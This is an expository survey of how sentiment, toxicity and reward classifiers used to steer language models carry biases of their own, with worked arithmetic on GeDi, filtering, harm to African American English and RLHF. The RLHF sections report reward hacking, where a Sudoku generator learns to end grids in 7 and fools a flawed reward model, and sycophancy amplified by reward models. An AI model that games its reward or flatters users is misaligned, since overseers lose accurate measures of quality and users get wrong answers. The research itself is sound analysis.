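The same λ has a different effect in each regularizer, because their penalties differ in size. It is fairer to compare models with similar measured bias, and among those the sentiment regularizer kept more of the meaning. The classifier therefore seems to have helped focus the penalty on sentiment, though the penalty clearly affected other things too.

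Huang and colleagues measured sentiment with three evaluators:

- Google's analyzer, which had also supplied the training labels.
- A version of BERT, a language model from Google, trained on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It was right on 92.7% of that collection's validation examples.
- A simple word counter. With p positive and n negative words from a fixed list, the score is p/(p + n), or 0.5 if the text contains none. It was right on only 69.6% of the same examples.

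The bias decreased according to all three evaluators. Their scores on 100 generated sentences correlated with human ratings at 0.75, 0.79 and 0.67, in the order listed.

The researchers also had people rate the sentiment of 50 continuations of "You are a designer, and you" and 50 of "You are an accountant, and you", then calculated the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of ratings. It was 0.333 for the original news model and 0.056 for the sentiment-regularized one at λ = 100. With so few sentences, two identical distributions would differ by roughly 0.05 by chance, so the gap for this pair had practically closed. For "Libya is" and "Iceland is", the distance fell less, from 0.291 to 0.155. These ratings are the best evidence that the method works, since they don't depend on a classifier, but they cover only one of the 406 pairs of occupations and one of the 45 pairs of countries.

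### A classifier that favors one group

In a footnote, Huang and colleagues concede that their classifier may itself be biased. Suppose it scores every text about group A 0.10 too high and gets group B right:

classifier score for A = true sentiment of A + 0.10

classifier score for B = true sentiment of B

A penalty on the difference between the scores is zero when the scores are equal, and then

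true sentiment of A = true sentiment of B − 0.10

The penalty has reached its minimum, but A's text is 0.10 less positive than B's. The outcome is worse if the generator was fair to begin with, because training then creates a gap where there was none. For example, if both groups' texts have a true sentiment of 0.60, the classifier scores A's at 0.70 and B's at 0.60, and the penalty pushes the two scores together. Raising λ brings the true gap closer to the full 0.10, at which point an audit with the same classifier would show perfect fairness. This arithmetic is simplified, since the sentiment regularizer compares lists of numbers instead of single scores, but a consistent classifier error can distort that comparison in the same way.

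Real classifiers have offsets much larger than 0.10, at least on short neutral sentences. In *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?*, Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi (2019) tested three sentiment classifiers on 800 plain statements that someone has one of 20 jobs. Their version of BERT, trained on nearly the same film reviews as Huang's, gave "scientist" an average score of 0.99 and "truck driver" 0.34. The scores tended to be higher for better-paid jobs. The two simpler classifiers rated "secretary" highly, which the researchers traced to favorable reviews of the 2002 film *Secretary*.

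Google's analyzer had also shown bias. Motherboard's *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017) reported that it rated "I'm Christian" positive and "I'm a Jew" slightly negative, and that it gave negative scores to statements about being homosexual. Google apologized and promised to correct the problem, according to Matsakis's *Google Is Sorry its Sentiment Analyzer is Biased*. Motherboard found that the analyzer reliably rated people's names neutral, which is mildly reassuring for the part of Huang's work that used names, but did not test occupations.

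Using three evaluators only partly guards against this. Google's analyzer can't serve as an independent check because the penalty learned from its labels. The other two can, and their agreement makes it unlikely that training merely exploited a quirk of Google's analyzer. But different classifiers can share an error. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) found that most of 219 systems gave slightly different scores to sentences that differed only in the gender or race of the person mentioned, though the direction varied. Of 46 systems that rated anger, 21 gave significantly higher scores to the sentences about women and 13 to those about men. Comparing several classifiers would reveal that kind of error, but it would not have exposed the problem with "truck driver", which had the lowest score in all three of Bhaskaran and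 Bhallamudi's classifiers.

The word counter is the better safeguard here, because its list contains no occupations and it has learned no associations with them. But it is the least accurate of the three, and it gives 0.5 to a gloomy text that contains no listed word. For example, it might count a sentence about canceled engagements and hefty fees as neutral.

### A classifier that also encodes identity

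A classifier can rate every group correctly and still do damage if the layer used for the penalty contains more than sentiment. Suppose that layer has two numbers, the first for sentiment and the second for the kind of work. "Baker" gives (0.8, 0.6) and "accountant" gives (0.8, −0.6). The sentiment is identical, but the cosine distance is

1 − (0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.72

The language model can reduce this penalty only by making the two kinds of work look more alike. The sentiment regularizer then in effect acts like the embedding regularizer and removes the difference between a baker and an accountant.

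Indirect evidence suggests that sentiment classifiers do carry such extra information. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets, with equal numbers of tweets in African American English and standard American English for each sentiment, so that dialect gave no clue to the label. A second network that received only the first one's hidden state still identified the dialect 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With DeepMoji, a widely used network trained to predict emojis for 1.2 billion tweets, the figure was 84.7%. These results concern the writer's dialect, not an occupation named in the text, but Huang's classifier is if anything more exposed to such extra information, because its input is the full hidden state of a language model.

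The fall in mentions of the occupation, from 9.9% to 2.4%, would be expected if the classifier layer encoded occupations, but it doesn't prove that the layer did. Words associated with a job often carry sentiment themselves. For example, "creative" was among the words most typical of the designer texts, and because it is a compliment, even a perfect sentiment penalty might discourage it. Huang and colleagues' results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

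This problem shows up only in the measures of meaning. A generator that writes the same text for every occupation gets a perfect fairness score from every evaluator, so adding more evaluators would not help.

### Penalties on single words

Two slightly earlier methods tried to reduce gender bias without a sentiment classifier. Both need a list of word pairs such as "man" and "woman".

Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, worked on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words inside a model. They subtracted the embedding of one word in each pair from that of the other, and found the few directions B that account for at least half of the variation in these differences. The penalty is

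L_B = λ ‖N B‖²

where N contains the embeddings of words that should be neutral, so the penalty grows with how far those words lean toward either gender. They measured bias by how unevenly words appeared near male and female words in generated text. In a model trained on Daily Mail articles, this fell from 0.51 without the penalty to 0.34 at λ = 0.5, then rose to 0.62 at λ = 1. More steering made the result worse than none.

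Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, acted on the model's predictions instead. At each position in the text, their penalty is the average over all G pairs of

| log( P(female word) / P(male word) ) |

If a model gives "she" a probability of 0.01 and "he" 0.03, that pair contributes 1.10, while a pair with equal probabilities contributes nothing. At λ = 1, the unevenness around gendered words fell from 0.531 to 0.218, while perplexity rose from 117.8 to 121.0. Adding a copy of the training text with the genders swapped did about as well on this measure (0.208) but left much more bias in predictions about occupations. Combining the two methods gave the best results.

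These penalties need no classifier, but they can affect only what the word list covers. Qian and colleagues point out that "pregnant" has no male counterpart, and their penalty pulls the probabilities of "he" and "she" together even where the sentence already makes clear which is right. Neither method could have found the baker and accountant problem, where the bias is in the sentiment of a whole continuation rather than in any one word. Huang and colleagues used a classifier to address that kind of bias.

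### What later work kept

Others have adopted the measurement more visibly than the penalty. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the language model Gopher, reused the group fairness score, the occupation and country words, and Google's analyzer. The testing package *LangFair* (2025) includes sentiment comparisons of this kind, and *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) recommends the Wasserstein distance under the name Counterfactual Sentiment Parity. Anyone who uses these tests still has to pick a sentiment classifier, and an offset in that classifier distorts the test just as it distorts the penalty. The package *FairLangProc* (2025) includes a regularizer related to the embedding regularizer, but cites a separate 2020 paper as its source.

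The closest modern counterpart uses rewards. In work done at Meta, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*) trained a language model on pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and penalized differences between the rewards of the answers. They first sorted the pairs by whether the answer should change. Cooking instructions should be the same for a Black and a white user, but a request for notable female filmmakers needs a different answer from one for male filmmakers. Their main experiments used only pairs whose answers should stay the same, which lowers the risk of erasing differences that matter.

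They also met the offset problem in practice, as their reward model scored identical answers about 0.24 higher, on its own scale, when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. Equalizing average rewards across the two prompts would have built this offset into the answers. Instead, they took the answers to the male prompt, used rules to swap the gendered words, and scored them under the female prompt alongside the answers written for that prompt, then did the same in the other direction. Any constant bonus for one prompt then applies to both sets of answers and cancels out.

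A panel of language models rated this method's answers the most even-handed of the four tested. Another method, closer to the embedding regularizer, matched the probabilities of the next word under the two prompts. It did well on multiple-choice tests of bias but clearly worse on longer answers, where the two responses began alike and then diverged. All four methods slowed the growth of bias during reinforcement learning, but none kept it at the model's starting level.

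## Toxicity classifiers that guide or filter generation

Huang and colleagues had to train their language model further for their sentiment classifier to affect its output. Several well-known methods for reducing toxic text instead leave a trained model's parameters unchanged. They use a toxicity classifier to shift the model's word probabilities during generation, or to reject completed texts. Developers also use such classifiers before training, to remove toxic documents from the training data.

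### PPLM: changing the hidden states

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steer a language model by altering the hidden states it has stored for the text so far, just before it picks the next word. Their method, PPLM, goes through these steps for every word:

1. The language model reads the text so far and computes its hidden states.
2. A small classifier uses the hidden states to estimate the probability that the text is nontoxic.
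3. The program computes the gradient of that probability's logarithm. For each stored number, the gradient gives the direction and size of its effect on the classifier's estimate.
4. The program moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that raises the estimate. It usually takes three to ten such steps.
5. The language model predicts the next word from the altered states, and the program draws one.

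If H stands for the stored states, ΔH for the total change to them and g for the gradient, each step is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

where α sets the step size and γ controls how far the program evens out large and small gradients.

The classifier has about a thousand parameters, while the GPT-2 model it steers has 345 million. Without constraints, PPLM's updates soon produce unrealistic text that the classifier scores well. PPLM therefore includes a KL penalty in the gradient and mixes the altered word probabilities with the original ones before sampling each word. Both measures keep the text close to what the unsteered model would write, which protects fluency but doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes.

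For toxicity, the researchers trained the classifier on comments that people had labeled for Jigsaw. They gave GPT-2 strings of text that other researchers had designed to provoke racist output, and the share of toxic continuations fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. The results were less clear with ordinary one-word openings, where the share fell from 10% to 6% after "Asians" and from 12% to 4% after "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% after "Blacks".

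### GeDi: multiplying the word probabilities

PPLM is slow because it repeats its calculations several times per token. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reports that PPLM took 3.1 seconds per token with the largest GPT-2 model, compared with 0.06 seconds without steering. The GeDi method took 0.095 seconds.

GeDi uses a second, smaller language model as a guide. The guide is trained on toxic and nontoxic comments, each starting with a code for its class, so it can predict the next word with either code. Suppose the two classes are equally likely so far, and the guide gives "idiot" a probability of 0.004 with the toxic code and 0.001 with the nontoxic one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the text is nontoxic if it continues with "idiot" is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.004), or 20%. Two runs of the guide give this figure for every word in the vocabulary, while an ordinary classifier would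 need a separate run for each word.

GeDi then multiplies:

P_steered(next word) ∝ P(next word | text so far) · P(nontoxic | text so far and next word)^ω

The exponent ω sets the steering strength. At ω = 1, the formula matches the probability rule given earlier for choosing words, and higher values give the classifier more weight than that rule does. Krause and colleagues used ω = 30 in most of their experiments. GeDi also discards many of the words with the lowest class probabilities.

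Whatever the two classes have in common cancels out in Bayes' rule. A guide trained on positive and negative film reviews doesn't push a story toward films, because film words are about equally likely in both classes. African American English (AAE) doesn't cancel out, because annotators label too much of it as toxic, which makes it more common in comments labeled toxic than in those labeled nontoxic.

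Human raters scored 100 texts from each system for toxicity, from 1 (none) to 3. The average fell from 1.45 for plain GPT-2 to 1.17 with GeDi, and the raters liked the writing slightly better. An early version of GeDi sometimes produced very short texts that stopped in mid-sentence. Krause and colleagues suspect that the guide could assign a high probability to "nontoxic" only once a text had ended, so ending early raised the score. They fixed this by adding a constant that favored "nontoxic".

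### How the exponent magnifies a small bias

Suppose a classifier gives harmless AAE a 0.70 chance of being nontoxic and harmless mainstream English 0.95. Two candidate words would continue a sentence, one in each dialect. GeDi's formula multiplies the AAE word's weight, relative to the other word's, by

(0.70 / 0.95)^ω

The effect depends on ω and on how likely the AAE word was before steering:

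| ω | Relative weight of AAE | Chance of the AAE word if it was 50% | If it was 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 42% | 87% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 5% | 30% |
| 30 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.09% |

The last column shows what might happen if a user writes in AAE and the language model would normally continue in the same dialect. The model still does so at ω = 1 but almost never does at ω = 30. This drop comes from a single choice between two words, before GeDi discards any candidates.

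An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this problem, because with a cut-off of 0.5 the classifier correctly labels both texts nontoxic. The harm comes from the exponent ω, which magnifies the gap between their scores of 0.70 and 0.95. At ω = 10, harmless AAE gets about the same relative weight as a text with a 95% predicted probability of being toxic gets at ω = 1.

### Filters on finished texts and on training data

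Output filtering needs no access to the model's probabilities. One form, best-of-N, samples N texts and keeps the one with the lowest toxicity score. Other versions stop at the first text that scores below a limit.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so shrinking the gap between dialects doesn't help unless it closes. Suppose a model writes only harmless texts, half of them in AAE, and a program uses the same classifier to pick the best of ten. It will choose an AAE text only when all ten are in AAE, which happens about one time in a thousand. The result would be the same if the scores for the two dialects were 0.94 and 0.95. Real scores vary from text to text, which softens the effect.

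Training-text filtering happens before the generator is trained. Developers score every document in a collection for toxicity and drop those above a threshold. A variant that needs less compute continues training a finished model on nontoxic text only. The classifier doesn't run during generation, but its mistakes still affect the model, because text it wrongly flagged is missing from the filtered training data.

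### Variants: DExperts, FUDGE and reward-augmented decoding

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replace the classifier with two language models, an "expert" trained on nontoxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones:

P_steered(word) ∝ P(word) · (P_expert(word) / P_anti-expert(word))^α

In DExperts, a word gains probability if the expert model assigns it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and α sets the steering strength. Adapting the method takes little data, since an anti-expert trained on only about 650 toxic comments reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. The expert and anti-expert learned from human labels, although Hartmann and colleagues list DExperts among the methods that learned from Perspective API's scores. Liu and colleagues used the API to score the results for toxicity and to select training text for a rival method.

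*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), by contrast, uses a classifier that can judge unfinished text. Yang and Klein cut each training text off at every possible point and gave every fragment the label of the whole, so the classifier learned to predict how a text would turn out. They tested it on poetry, topics and formality, not toxicity. When asked for a line that rhymes with "fear", the system ended with "That's pretty clear", choosing "pretty" so that the rhyme fell on the right syllable. Yang and Klein multiply the language model's probabilities by the plain class probability, as GeDi would at ω = 1, and point out that giving the classifier more weight would depart from the rules of probability.

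*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) multiplies the probability of each leading candidate word by e^(β · score), using a score from a small reward model trained on 2 million of Jigsaw's comments. A higher β means stronger steering here, the opposite of its effect in the KL penalty. If African American English (AAE) wording scored 0.70 and the alternative scored 0.95, the relative weight of the AAE wording at β = 10 would be e^(−2.5), or about 0.08. The method adds only about 3% to the computation needed to run a language model with 65 billion parameters.

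Liu and colleagues compared several methods on 10,000 harmless sentence openings, with 25 continuations of each:

| Method | Openings with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without steering | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM (1,000 openings) | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Continued training on nontoxic text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts (large) | 12.8% | 32.4 |

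Perspective API classified the text as toxic or not. A larger GPT-2 model computed the perplexity, a measure of how unusual the generated text is. In a separate comparison of single continuations, human raters also judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 more often than the reverse, but by only 10 percentage points. The difference should be smaller there because the table counts the most toxic of 25 continuations.

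### Perplexity on African American English

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested how such methods affect language used by minorities. They steered GPT-2 with PPLM, GeDi, a filter that chose from ten outputs, and further training on nontoxic comments. All four methods relied on Civil Comments, a public Jigsaw collection, after the researchers had removed comments on which annotators disagreed.

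They then measured how well the steered models predicted real tweets. One collection paired tweets in AAE with mainstream English versions that had the same content. Another contained 1,000 tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They used Perspective API to exclude toxic tweets, which probably also removed some harmless AAE that toxicity classifiers tend to flag. If so, the test understates the problem.

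PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the harmless mainstream tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. GeDi's default ω of 30 made perplexity nearly infinite, so the researchers set ω to 0.3 for their main comparison. GeDi raises each word's class probability to the power ω, so at the default setting a class probability of 0.3 becomes about 2 in 10 quadrillion. Perplexity depends on the probability of every word in the tweet, so one such word can make it extremely large.

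Increasing ω widened the perplexity gap between the dialects. Perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE as on mainstream English without steering, and almost 400 times as high with strong steering. At that strength, the model typically assigned the actual next word in an AAE tweet a probability almost 400 times smaller than in a mainstream one.

The researchers caution that part of the damage comes from training the steering methods on comments and testing them on tweets, which would raise perplexity somewhat even with perfect labels. They make this point about mainstream tweets, but it could also explain part of the gap between the dialects. AAE tweets are probably less like the comments than mainstream tweets are, and steering a model toward the style of comments would then raise perplexity more on AAE even if no annotator had misjudged the dialect. The experiment did not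 include a classifier trained on corrected labels, which would have separated the two causes.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of how the output reads, so Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers compare steered continuations with plain GPT-2's. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity. The output filter reduced it least, because GPT-2 rarely wrote a harmless continuation of a toxic prompt for the filter to choose. But more than 80% of annotators found GeDi's text less relevant to the topic than GPT-2's, and every method except continued training made the text less fluent.

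Quality fell more after AAE prompts than after mainstream ones on all three measures: relevance, fluency and style. Raters preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half as often after AAE prompts. In one example, the prompt was a tweet about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued the mainstream version with a grammatical clause and the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". Since the raters compared each continuation with GPT-2's for the same prompt, GPT-2's weakness in AAE doesn't explain the difference. Fifty prompts per dialect is a small sample, but the ratings agree with the perplexity results.

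### When most of the flagged text is harmless

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) ran a larger study at DeepMind that measured toxicity with human ratings as well as Perspective API. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on C4, a large collection of web pages, and trained other versions on copies of C4 without the documents that Perspective API scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. They also tried PPLM and output filtering, which involved generating up to four texts and scoring them with a different toxicity classifier.

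The table gives the share of sentence openings for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective API:

| Method | Harmless openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% |
| PPLM | 25% | 76% |
| Training text filtered at 0.05 | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| All three | 1% | 8% |

Human ratings confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity. For each setting, at least three people rated each of 300 continuations, and the average rating fell in roughly the same order as the API's scores.

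Among continuations that still scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic texts than expected from the scores, and the mismatch grew as steering became stronger. After the strongest steering, most of the high-scoring texts were harmless, including a tasting note for a Belgian-style ale (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons (0.95).

Steering can increase the share of a classifier's flags that are wrong, even if the classifier doesn't change. Suppose it flags 90 toxic texts and 10 harmless ones out of a thousand. If steering removes 85 of the toxic texts but only two of the harmless ones, eight of the 13 remaining flags are wrong. A developer who keeps optimizing to remove those 13 will mostly remove harmless text.

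Identity words were overrepresented among the outputs still flagged as toxic. Of the outputs that scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of those from the model with the most strictly filtered training text and 4.1% of those from the standard model. It appeared in 0.7% of all the standard model's outputs. The filtered model produced far fewer high-scoring texts, so the larger share doesn't mean that it used the word more. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged continuations and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

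Perspective API scores were also misleading about the effect on dialects. With tweets as prompts, the share of prompts with at least one high-scoring continuation fell from 72% to 22% for AAE and from 59% to 14% for mainstream English, which suggests that AAE prompts still led to more toxicity. People who rated 100 continuations per group saw no such gap. Their average toxicity rating fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for AAE and from 0.10 to 0.04 for mainstream English, with standard errors of about 0.03. This suggests that the classifier caused most of the apparent gap in the filtered model's output.

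### What filtering did to the language model

Filtering the training text reduced the model's general ability. With the strictest threshold, the model predicted C4 documents about as well as a model less than a third its size trained on all the text. Its accuracy at predicting words from long passages fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Raters still found its continuations about as grammatical and understandable as the standard model's.

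Filtering raised the loss more for some groups than for others, and it can create new disadvantages as well as worsen existing ones. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414 per token, but after filtering it did worse on those about women. Its loss had been lower for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), but filtering raised the loss most for Hispanic Americans.

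Only 0.07% of C4 documents are in African American English (AAE), and the standard model's loss was already higher on AAE tweets (5.53) than on mainstream ones (4.77). Filtering increased both losses and widened the gap between them. This supports Xu and colleagues' finding with another model and a different steering method. The tests again used tweets, so they don't fully settle whether the finding holds for other kinds of text.

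### Why a small loss gap can hide bias

Welbl and colleagues warn that loss can also make a biased filter look harmless. Consider a filter that accepts a finished text x with probability c(x) and otherwise has the model start over. To keep the program from running forever, every text has at least some small chance ε of getting through. If the model writes x with probability p(x), the filtered system produces it with probability

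p_filtered(x) = p(x) · c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance rate over everything the model writes. Z is at most 1, so dividing by it can't make the result smaller, and c(x) is at least ε. Therefore

p_filtered(x) ≥ ε · p(x)

Taking negative logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens n turns this into a statement about loss:

loss per token with the filter ≤ loss per token without it − ln(ε) / n

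The filter can therefore add at most −ln(ε)/n to the loss per token. Suppose a classifier flags every text about actresses as toxic, and the filter lets through only one in 10,000 of them. For a text of 500 tokens, the added loss is at most 9.2 / 500, or about 0.02 per token. That is less than 1% of a loss of 3.41, even though the system would almost never write about an actress. The increase is so small because the penalty for rejection applies once per document and is averaged over all its tokens.

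In Welbl and colleagues' test, a filter that picked the best of four texts raised the loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13 per token for every group they examined. A large gap in loss between groups would be evidence of bias, but these small, similar figures don't show that the filter treated the groups alike.

The bound applies to filters on complete texts, whereas GeDi changes the probabilities at every token. GeDi can therefore penalize a text in AAE hundreds of times, which probably helps explain the very large ratios that Xu and colleagues found. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so an increase in the ratio from 3 to 400 corresponds to an extra loss of about 4.9 per token. Xu and colleagues left output filtering out of their perplexity results because it doesn't change the model's own probabilities, but their crowdworkers could still detect its effects.

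Filtering training text can cause the same problem. A new model that perfectly copied the filtered system would have the same small gaps in loss and the same missing subjects. To find out whether a steered model still writes about actresses, or in African American English (AAE), researchers have to generate text and count how often it does.

### The end of Perspective API

Most of these experiments used Perspective API to select or grade text, and the service closes after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It is not offering users direct help to move to a replacement.

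Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reported, citing Jigsaw's engineering lead, that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used the API to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. As described earlier, if the same API does both, its filtering mistakes could improve a model's toxicity score.

Jigsaw's unannounced retraining also made published results hard to compare. Rescoring with a later version of the API changed the ranking of 37 language models in a widely used benchmark, and Deng and Raffel rescored all the earlier methods' output because the API had changed. After the API closes, nobody will be able to rescore earlier output or score a new method's output on the old scale.

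Hartmann and colleagues have published the API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these audit data to study the API's errors or to check how closely a new classifier reproduces them, but not to score the texts that a newly steered model writes. The data also don't show why the API flagged so much AAE. Finding out would require the annotation guidelines and information about the annotators. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the guidelines and the model versions.

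None of the replacements that Hartmann and colleagues examined solves the problem. Detoxify, the most popular open one, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, and its developers warn in the documentation of bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's free moderation service can change without a change of name, as Perspective API did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users write their own definition of harmful text, but the results depend on how each team words it. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise open classifiers with fixed versions.

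Their paper is a position paper that doesn't test the alternatives on the same data, so it can't show which treats AAE best. They also acknowledge that Perspective API's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it. Closed competitors may be just as biased.

Researchers were still using Perspective API in its last year. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the DExperts experiments on GPT-2, uses the API to score toxicity, and lists the API's possible bias against AAE as a limitation. The researchers stored every raw response, so others can at least check their calculations after the service shuts down.

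## Rewards in reinforcement learning and how optimization enlarges small errors

Because reinforcement learning adjusts the generator over many rounds, the effect of a small error in the reward model can build up. The usual training objective has an exact solution, so one can calculate how much a given error will affect the generator.

### The objective and its solution

Developers usually train the generator π to maximize

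average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and the average covers the texts that π writes. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the text, while the KL penalty applies to each token. The penalty for a token is β times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two models give it.

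To find the best π for a prompt x, define a new distribution over texts y:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r = β · ln(π* / π_ref) + β · ln Z. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π / π_ref), so the objective becomes

β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the generator. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so the best generator is π*. Its probability for each text is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

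If one text's reward is higher than another's by 1, its probability relative to the other's increases by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,026 at β = 0.1. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. The solution resembles GeDi's formula when the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability. The factor exp(reward/β) is then that probability raised to the power 1/β, and 1/β corresponds to GeDi's exponent ω, applied to whole texts.

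In practice, training only approximates π* because the generator has limited capacity and developers have limited computing time. The generator also can't learn to use a cue that never appears in the texts it samples during training.

### From 1% of texts to 99%

Suppose a stock phrase appears in 1% of the reference model's texts, and the reward model gives texts with the phrase 0.5 extra, all else equal. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a predicted preference of only 62%. The solution multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(0.5/β):

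| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of texts with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | more than 99% |

The KL divergence explains why the share rises so steeply. Putting the phrase in every text makes texts with the phrase 100 times as probable, which gives a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6. At β = 0.5, the penalty would be 2.3, far more than the reward the phrase adds. At β = 0.05, the penalty is only 0.23, so using the phrase almost every time increases the reward left after the penalty.

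A model can stop producing a kind of text with only a small increase in KL divergence. If 10% of the reference model's texts are in African American English (AAE), never writing in AAE adds only −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the divergence. Suppose the reward model subtracts 0.5 from a text's reward for being in AAE. At β = 0.1, the share of AAE falls from 10% to 0.07%. The KL penalty therefore does little to protect a minority dialect, because a model can drop the dialect and still match the reference model in nearly every other respect.

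In these examples, the cue adds the same amount to the reward of every text that contains it. More generally, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that how much more or less common a cue becomes depends on the average of exp(reward/β) among texts with the cue and among those without it. A few very high rewards can dominate that average. In an invented case, texts without the phrase all score 0.5, while 90% of those with it score 0 and the rest score 2. Texts with the phrase average only 0.2, so a developer who compared only average scores would expect the phrase to disappear. At β = 2 it does become slightly rarer, but at β = 0.5 it becomes more than twice as common, and at β = 0.1 it appears in practically every text.

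When steering is weak, the change in how often a cue appears is approximately the cue's covariance with the reward, divided by β. This covariance is positive when text with the cue has a higher average reward than text without it. Shapira and colleagues tested whether this difference in averages predicts the direction of change. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-reward answer out of N made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. The test confirms the direction of the effect but not its size, and it used best-of-N instead of full training.

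### Features that move without being rewarded

A reward can also change features it gives no weight to. Suppose that under the reference model, features such as length and tone follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each feature, and the other entries describe how the features vary together. Let the reward be a weighted sum of the features, with weights w. The reference density is proportional to exp(−½ (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ)), where φ is the list of features and μ their means. Multiplying it by exp(wᵀφ/β) and completing the square gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and new means:

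new means = μ + Σw / β

For example, suppose assertiveness and length each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The reward gives assertiveness a weight of 0.2 and ignores length. At β = 0.1, assertiveness increases by 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 standard deviations, and length by 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 1. The texts would get longer even though a developer who checked the reward model for a length bias would find none.

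A good quality can even decline when the reward model gives it a positive weight. If assertiveness has a weight of 0.4, accuracy has a weight of 0.1, and the correlation between them is −0.5, then accuracy changes by (−0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1) / 0.1 = −1 standard deviation. A negative correlation is plausible because Hosking and colleagues found that the answers that sounded most authoritative had the most factual errors.

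The same model shows what a given amount of drift buys. If s is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model, the average reward increases by s²/β and the KL divergence reaches s²/(2β²). Combining the two gives

increase in reward = s · √(2 · KL)

Quadrupling the KL divergence only doubles the increase in the learned score. Strong steering pushes real features to extreme values, where they are rarely Gaussian, so the formulas are most reliable for small shifts.

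### Sudokus that end in 7

Pang and colleagues, whose "united nations" example appeared earlier, tested how such errors grow during training. They used Sudoku, treated as text, because it has objectively right answers and let them fully control the spurious cue. The generator receives the first 36 to 80 numbers of a valid grid, read row by row, and must write the rest.

In their first experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on a million grids, half labeled valid and half invalid, to serve as the reward model. They mislabeled 500 invalid grids as valid, or 0.05% of the total. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier was right on 99.3% of its test examples, but when given 1,000 complete invalid grids ending in 7, it classified all of them as valid.

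A generator trained in the ordinary way on the grids labeled valid, including the mislabeled ones, completed 74.7% of its grids correctly. With reinforcement learning, about 85% of the grids soon ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, which should have meant that more than 80% of the grids were valid, but the share that were actually valid stayed below 15%. Ending a grid in 7 is presumably much easier to learn than the rules of Sudoku.

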